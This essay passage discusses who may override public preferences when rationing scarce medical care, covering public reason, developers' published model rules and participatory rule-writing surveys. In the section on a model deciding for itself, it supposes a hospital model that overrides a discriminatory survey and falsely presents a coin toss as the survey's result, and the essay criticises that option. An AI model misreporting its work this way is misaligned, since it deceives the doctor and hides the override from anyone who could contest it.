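Agencies can settle detailed questions that legislators leave open, and can often act before a dispute reaches court. But voters do not directly elect agency officials. In *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources*, Badano (2014) names five requirements for agencies that ration care. They should give the kind of reasons citizens can share, involve the public, be transparent, get their facts right and be able to revise their decisions. The federal refusal of Oregon's plan met at least the last requirement, since Oregon changed the plan and won approval seven months later.

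The requirement about reasons leaves agencies few criteria to choose from. Of the values commonly proposed for rationing, Badano accepts only priority for the worst-off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost. The two ventilator patients tie on all four, so an agency using this list could not prefer either. It also could not penalise heavy drinkers for their conduct, though it could consider whether drinking made a treatment less effective. The agency would involve the public in applying and balancing the four values, but not in adding new ones.

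### Reasons that others can accept

The demand for shareable reasons comes from Rawls, who called them public reasons. As Persad explains, Rawls thought that decisions about basic justice must be based on reasons that the decision-maker can reasonably expect others to accept. An official may privately believe that God wants equal treatment for immigrants, but in public she must appeal to something like equal citizenship or equal medical need. The opposing view, often called perfectionism, is that officials should do what is morally right even if they cannot expect others to understand or accept it.

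Persad illustrates the difference with a case in which a lottery is the morally correct way to allocate a scarce treatment, but the public strongly and reasonably prefers first come, first served. A perfectionist official holds the lottery anyway. An official who accepts public reason must first answer the case for the queue in terms its supporters could accept.

Public reason, like Tan and colleagues' test of what nobody could reasonably reject, favours a coin toss over a rule that puts immigrants last, and it does not give the majority a veto. Both views therefore allow an official to override the preference about birthplace. They differ mainly on questions where reasonable people disagree.

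Perfectionists can argue that a person who will die under an unjust rule should not have to wait until officials find an argument that others will accept. They can add that somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and that person may dismiss opponents as unreasonable. These are serious points, but in practice officials can only do what they believe is right. The people who wrote the Alabama guidelines that withheld ventilators from people with severe intellectual disabilities presumably believed they were right too. Having to justify a rule to the people it disadvantages gives those people a chance to expose the mistake. This is a reason for officials to rely on public reason, and a stronger one for developers, whose decisions can affect people in many countries.

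### Rules that people will not follow

A rule can be right and supported by good public reasons and still fail because too many people resist it. Persad imagines a transplant service that excludes patients with certain diseases because they would benefit too little. Even if the exclusion is right, the patients' families might object so strongly that the whole policy works less well. A second-best policy may then be the only one the service can carry out.

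Philosophers disagree about whether people's unwillingness to do what is fair affects what is just or only what is practical. For Rawls, a policy is not just if only superhumanly generous people could sustain it. G.A. Cohen thought that this unwillingness does not change what is fair, and that officials should consider it only when deciding how to put justice into practice. Cohen's view has an advantage when people resist out of prejudice, because it lets officials adapt to the resistance without calling the result just.

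Resistance can also come from prejudice, as in the imagined boycott of driverless cars that did not favour native-born pedestrians. If a transplant service lost donors because immigrants had gained equal access, excluding immigrants again might save lives. But it would give effect to the donors' prejudice, which *Palmore* forbids American courts to do in matters of race. Persad offers no formula for such conflicts, observing only that a flawed rule that is easy to apply may be worse than a good but difficult one. The service could try to avoid the choice by recruiting new donors or explaining the rule better. If it gave in, it should at least treat the exclusion as temporary and keep looking for ways to end it.

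### What developers' rules say

A company that writes rules for its models has less authority than a legislature, because nobody elected it to settle disputes between citizens. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals, taking account of everyone it affects. A system that puts immigrants last because the hospital operating it wants it to is directly aligned. Korinek and Balwit argue that conflicts between the two kinds call for governance, including laws and social norms, because technical improvements alone would make the system better at serving its operator.

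OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document that outsiders can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. Published rules are easier to contest than a programmer's secret change. But OpenAI decides which criticisms to accept, and people whose criticisms it rejects have no independent body to appeal to.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a principle called "Uphold fairness" and a section on avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups. OpenAI's researchers cite the section in connection with a request to avoid hiring women. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an earlier version as requiring models to comply with applicable laws. That is a platform rule, so it outranks instructions from users and from businesses that build on the model. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution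 for its Claude models similarly bars them from helping a business discriminate illegally against its users, whatever the business instructs.

Rules that refer to the law have some of the legislature's authority, but they do not prevent discrimination that the law permits. The lawfulness requirement in Kazeev and Phan's floor has the same limit. A broader fairness rule could prevent such discrimination, but the company would then decide what is fair.

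Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a few people make many of the most important choices in AI development. They want the public to have a say at every stage, from whether to build a system to how it behaves in use. They also worry that developers could use technical arguments to set public input aside. They would therefore let a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, decide how much weight to give each group's views.

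### Asking the public to help write the rules

Some companies have invited the public to contribute to the rules for their AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a language model and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers removed some statements, including hateful ones, and favoured those supported across groups of voters who otherwise disagreed. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting list were also in Anthropic's own. In tests, a model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's.

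The organisers had already overridden some participants when they removed hateful statements, so the vote does not show what an unfiltered public would have chosen. Their choice of participants also left out most of the world. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found only one attempt to make this kind of constitution more participatory, and it included only US citizens.

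For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited more widely, surveying about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on fairness. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

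The 80% figure is only indirect evidence that people support the Model Spec, because participants never read it. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise subjects it had left out.

Staff and a reasoning model looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' views, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes three of the outcomes:

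| What participants' answers supported | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted it, whatever the topic, politician or party | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | It fitted earlier plans but needed more research and safeguards |

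OpenAI overrode participants' preferences when it refused the change on tailored political content, and it had a reasonable case for doing so. Participants judged one answer at a time, so their rankings could not reflect what might happen if millions of voters received personalised propaganda. OpenAI also published its reason, which let others dispute it. But it did not ask the participants whether they still wanted the change once they knew the risk, or whether the proposals it adopted matched what they had meant.

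In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released the criteria behind the participants' judgements (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

One prompt came from an imaginary manager who considers women too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria that participants rated positively included warning him about the legal penalties, not repeating the stereotype and stating a clear moral objection. They rated helping him within the law negatively. A shorter version of the data, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that fit together, retains the legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype but drops the moral objection and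 a criterion for a neutral tone. A developer who followed these participants would not help the manager, so there was no need to override them.

That agreement depends on who took part and how researchers combine their ratings. In the full version, a criterion's influence is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it gets 5 × 2 = 10 points. Nobody else sees a criterion that one participant writes, so if its writer rates it at 10, it also gets 10 × 1 = 10 points. One participant with an extreme view can therefore have as much influence as 16 people with moderate ones, whether that view is a defence of a minority or a prejudice.

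Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, but do not mention removing prejudiced ones. They warn that a higher score is not always better, because it measures agreement with the people surveyed, which may conflict with principles such as safety. Publishing objectionable criteria in a dataset is useful because readers can see what people asked for. A company that trained a model on the scores would still have to decide which criteria to exclude.

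### When a model decides for itself

Written rules cannot settle every case. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that different models may apply the same sentence differently. Korinek and Balwit argue more generally that anyone who delegates a task has to leave some discretion to whoever carries it out, and that this discretion causes problems when the two have different goals.

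Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's model to rank the two ventilator patients using the survey, and no written rule mentions birthplace. The model could:

- follow the survey and recommend the native-born patient;
- decline to use birthplace, explain why and leave the decision to the doctor;
- recommend a coin toss and falsely present it as the survey's result.

The second response is the best because the doctor learns that the model has departed from the instructions, and can then disagree with it and ask the hospital to make a rule. The third also gives the immigrant a fair chance, but it deceives the doctor, and nobody can contest an override they do not know about. If the hospital's published rule instead gave some priority to younger patients, the model should normally apply the rule and mention that it is controversial, because reasonable people disagree about whether age should count.

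Scale is another reason for restraint. The Florida judge's mistake in *Palmore* affected one family, and a higher court could reverse it. If thousands of hospitals used the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them before anyone compared the results. Hospitals could reduce this danger by recording each time a model declines to follow a public preference and having people review the records.

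### What people think of correcting AI

Public support for reducing bias might give developers some authority to do it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important):

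| Feature | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Promoting positive values and an ideal view of society | 4.43 | 4.55 |

Average support for reducing bias was above the scale's midpoint of 4 in both countries, though lower than support for accuracy and safety. Support was higher among women than men, and higher among people on the left than conservatives. It was also slightly higher among people who strongly supported free speech, although in earlier research such people had often opposed moderation of what humans post online. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not see a model's output as equivalent to human speech.

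The question described reducing bias as "ensuring fairness and equity", which few people would oppose. It did not ask what counts as bias or who should decide. Someone who gave it a 7 might want a model to ignore birthplace, or might think models are biased against native-born people.

People mention fairness less often when they have to think of it themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from an earlier survey, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of answers, while 12% asked for fairness or an absence of discrimination. The other 88% did not necessarily oppose fairness, since the answers averaged only about 40 words.

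About 18% did not want AI to be biased or to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others complained of opposite biases, such as a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" or a "woke/liberal" one. People were more divided over restrictions on what a model may say. Of the 162 who mentioned them, 106 wanted them, 38 rejected them and 18 had mixed feelings. These counts are approximate, because two people who classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

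Together, the two studies suggest that many people would accept some correction of bias but would distrust a model that pushed its own opinions. A developer could respect both views by building a model that refuses to discriminate between patients but doesn't lecture the doctor about immigration.

### A preference against being overridden

Suppose the hospital asks the 100 respondents whether anyone may set aside the result of their survey, and 70 say no. They are 55 of the 60 who chose the native-born patient and 15 of the 40 who chose the immigrant. If the hospital treated this as a reason to follow the original survey, it would in effect count the wish to put immigrants last twice, and a determined majority could protect any prejudice by also voting against interference.

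Answers to the second question can still be useful to the hospital. The 15 people who chose the immigrant but oppose an override have no stake in the result they are defending. They may object to a company correcting the public, but might accept the same decision from a legislature or a court. Their answers are a reason to leave the override to someone the public can hold to account, and to make it openly. Strong opposition is also a sign that the new rule may not work without a better explanation.

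A preference against being overridden deserves much more weight when it concerns a person's own life. A patient who refuses a ventilator and does not want doctors to overrule her is defending control over her own body, whereas the 70 respondents are defending their control over somebody else's treatment.

People can also agree to overrides in advance. Someone who would vote for the native-born patient today may support a general law against discrimination because he knows he could belong to an unpopular minority if he moved abroad. Such support would give the override better authority than any company's rule could. A majority that never expects to need protection might reject the law, but the immigrant would still have the same claim to fair treatment. As far as the law allowed, the hospital could still refuse to use a system that ranked patients by birthplace, and publish its reasons.
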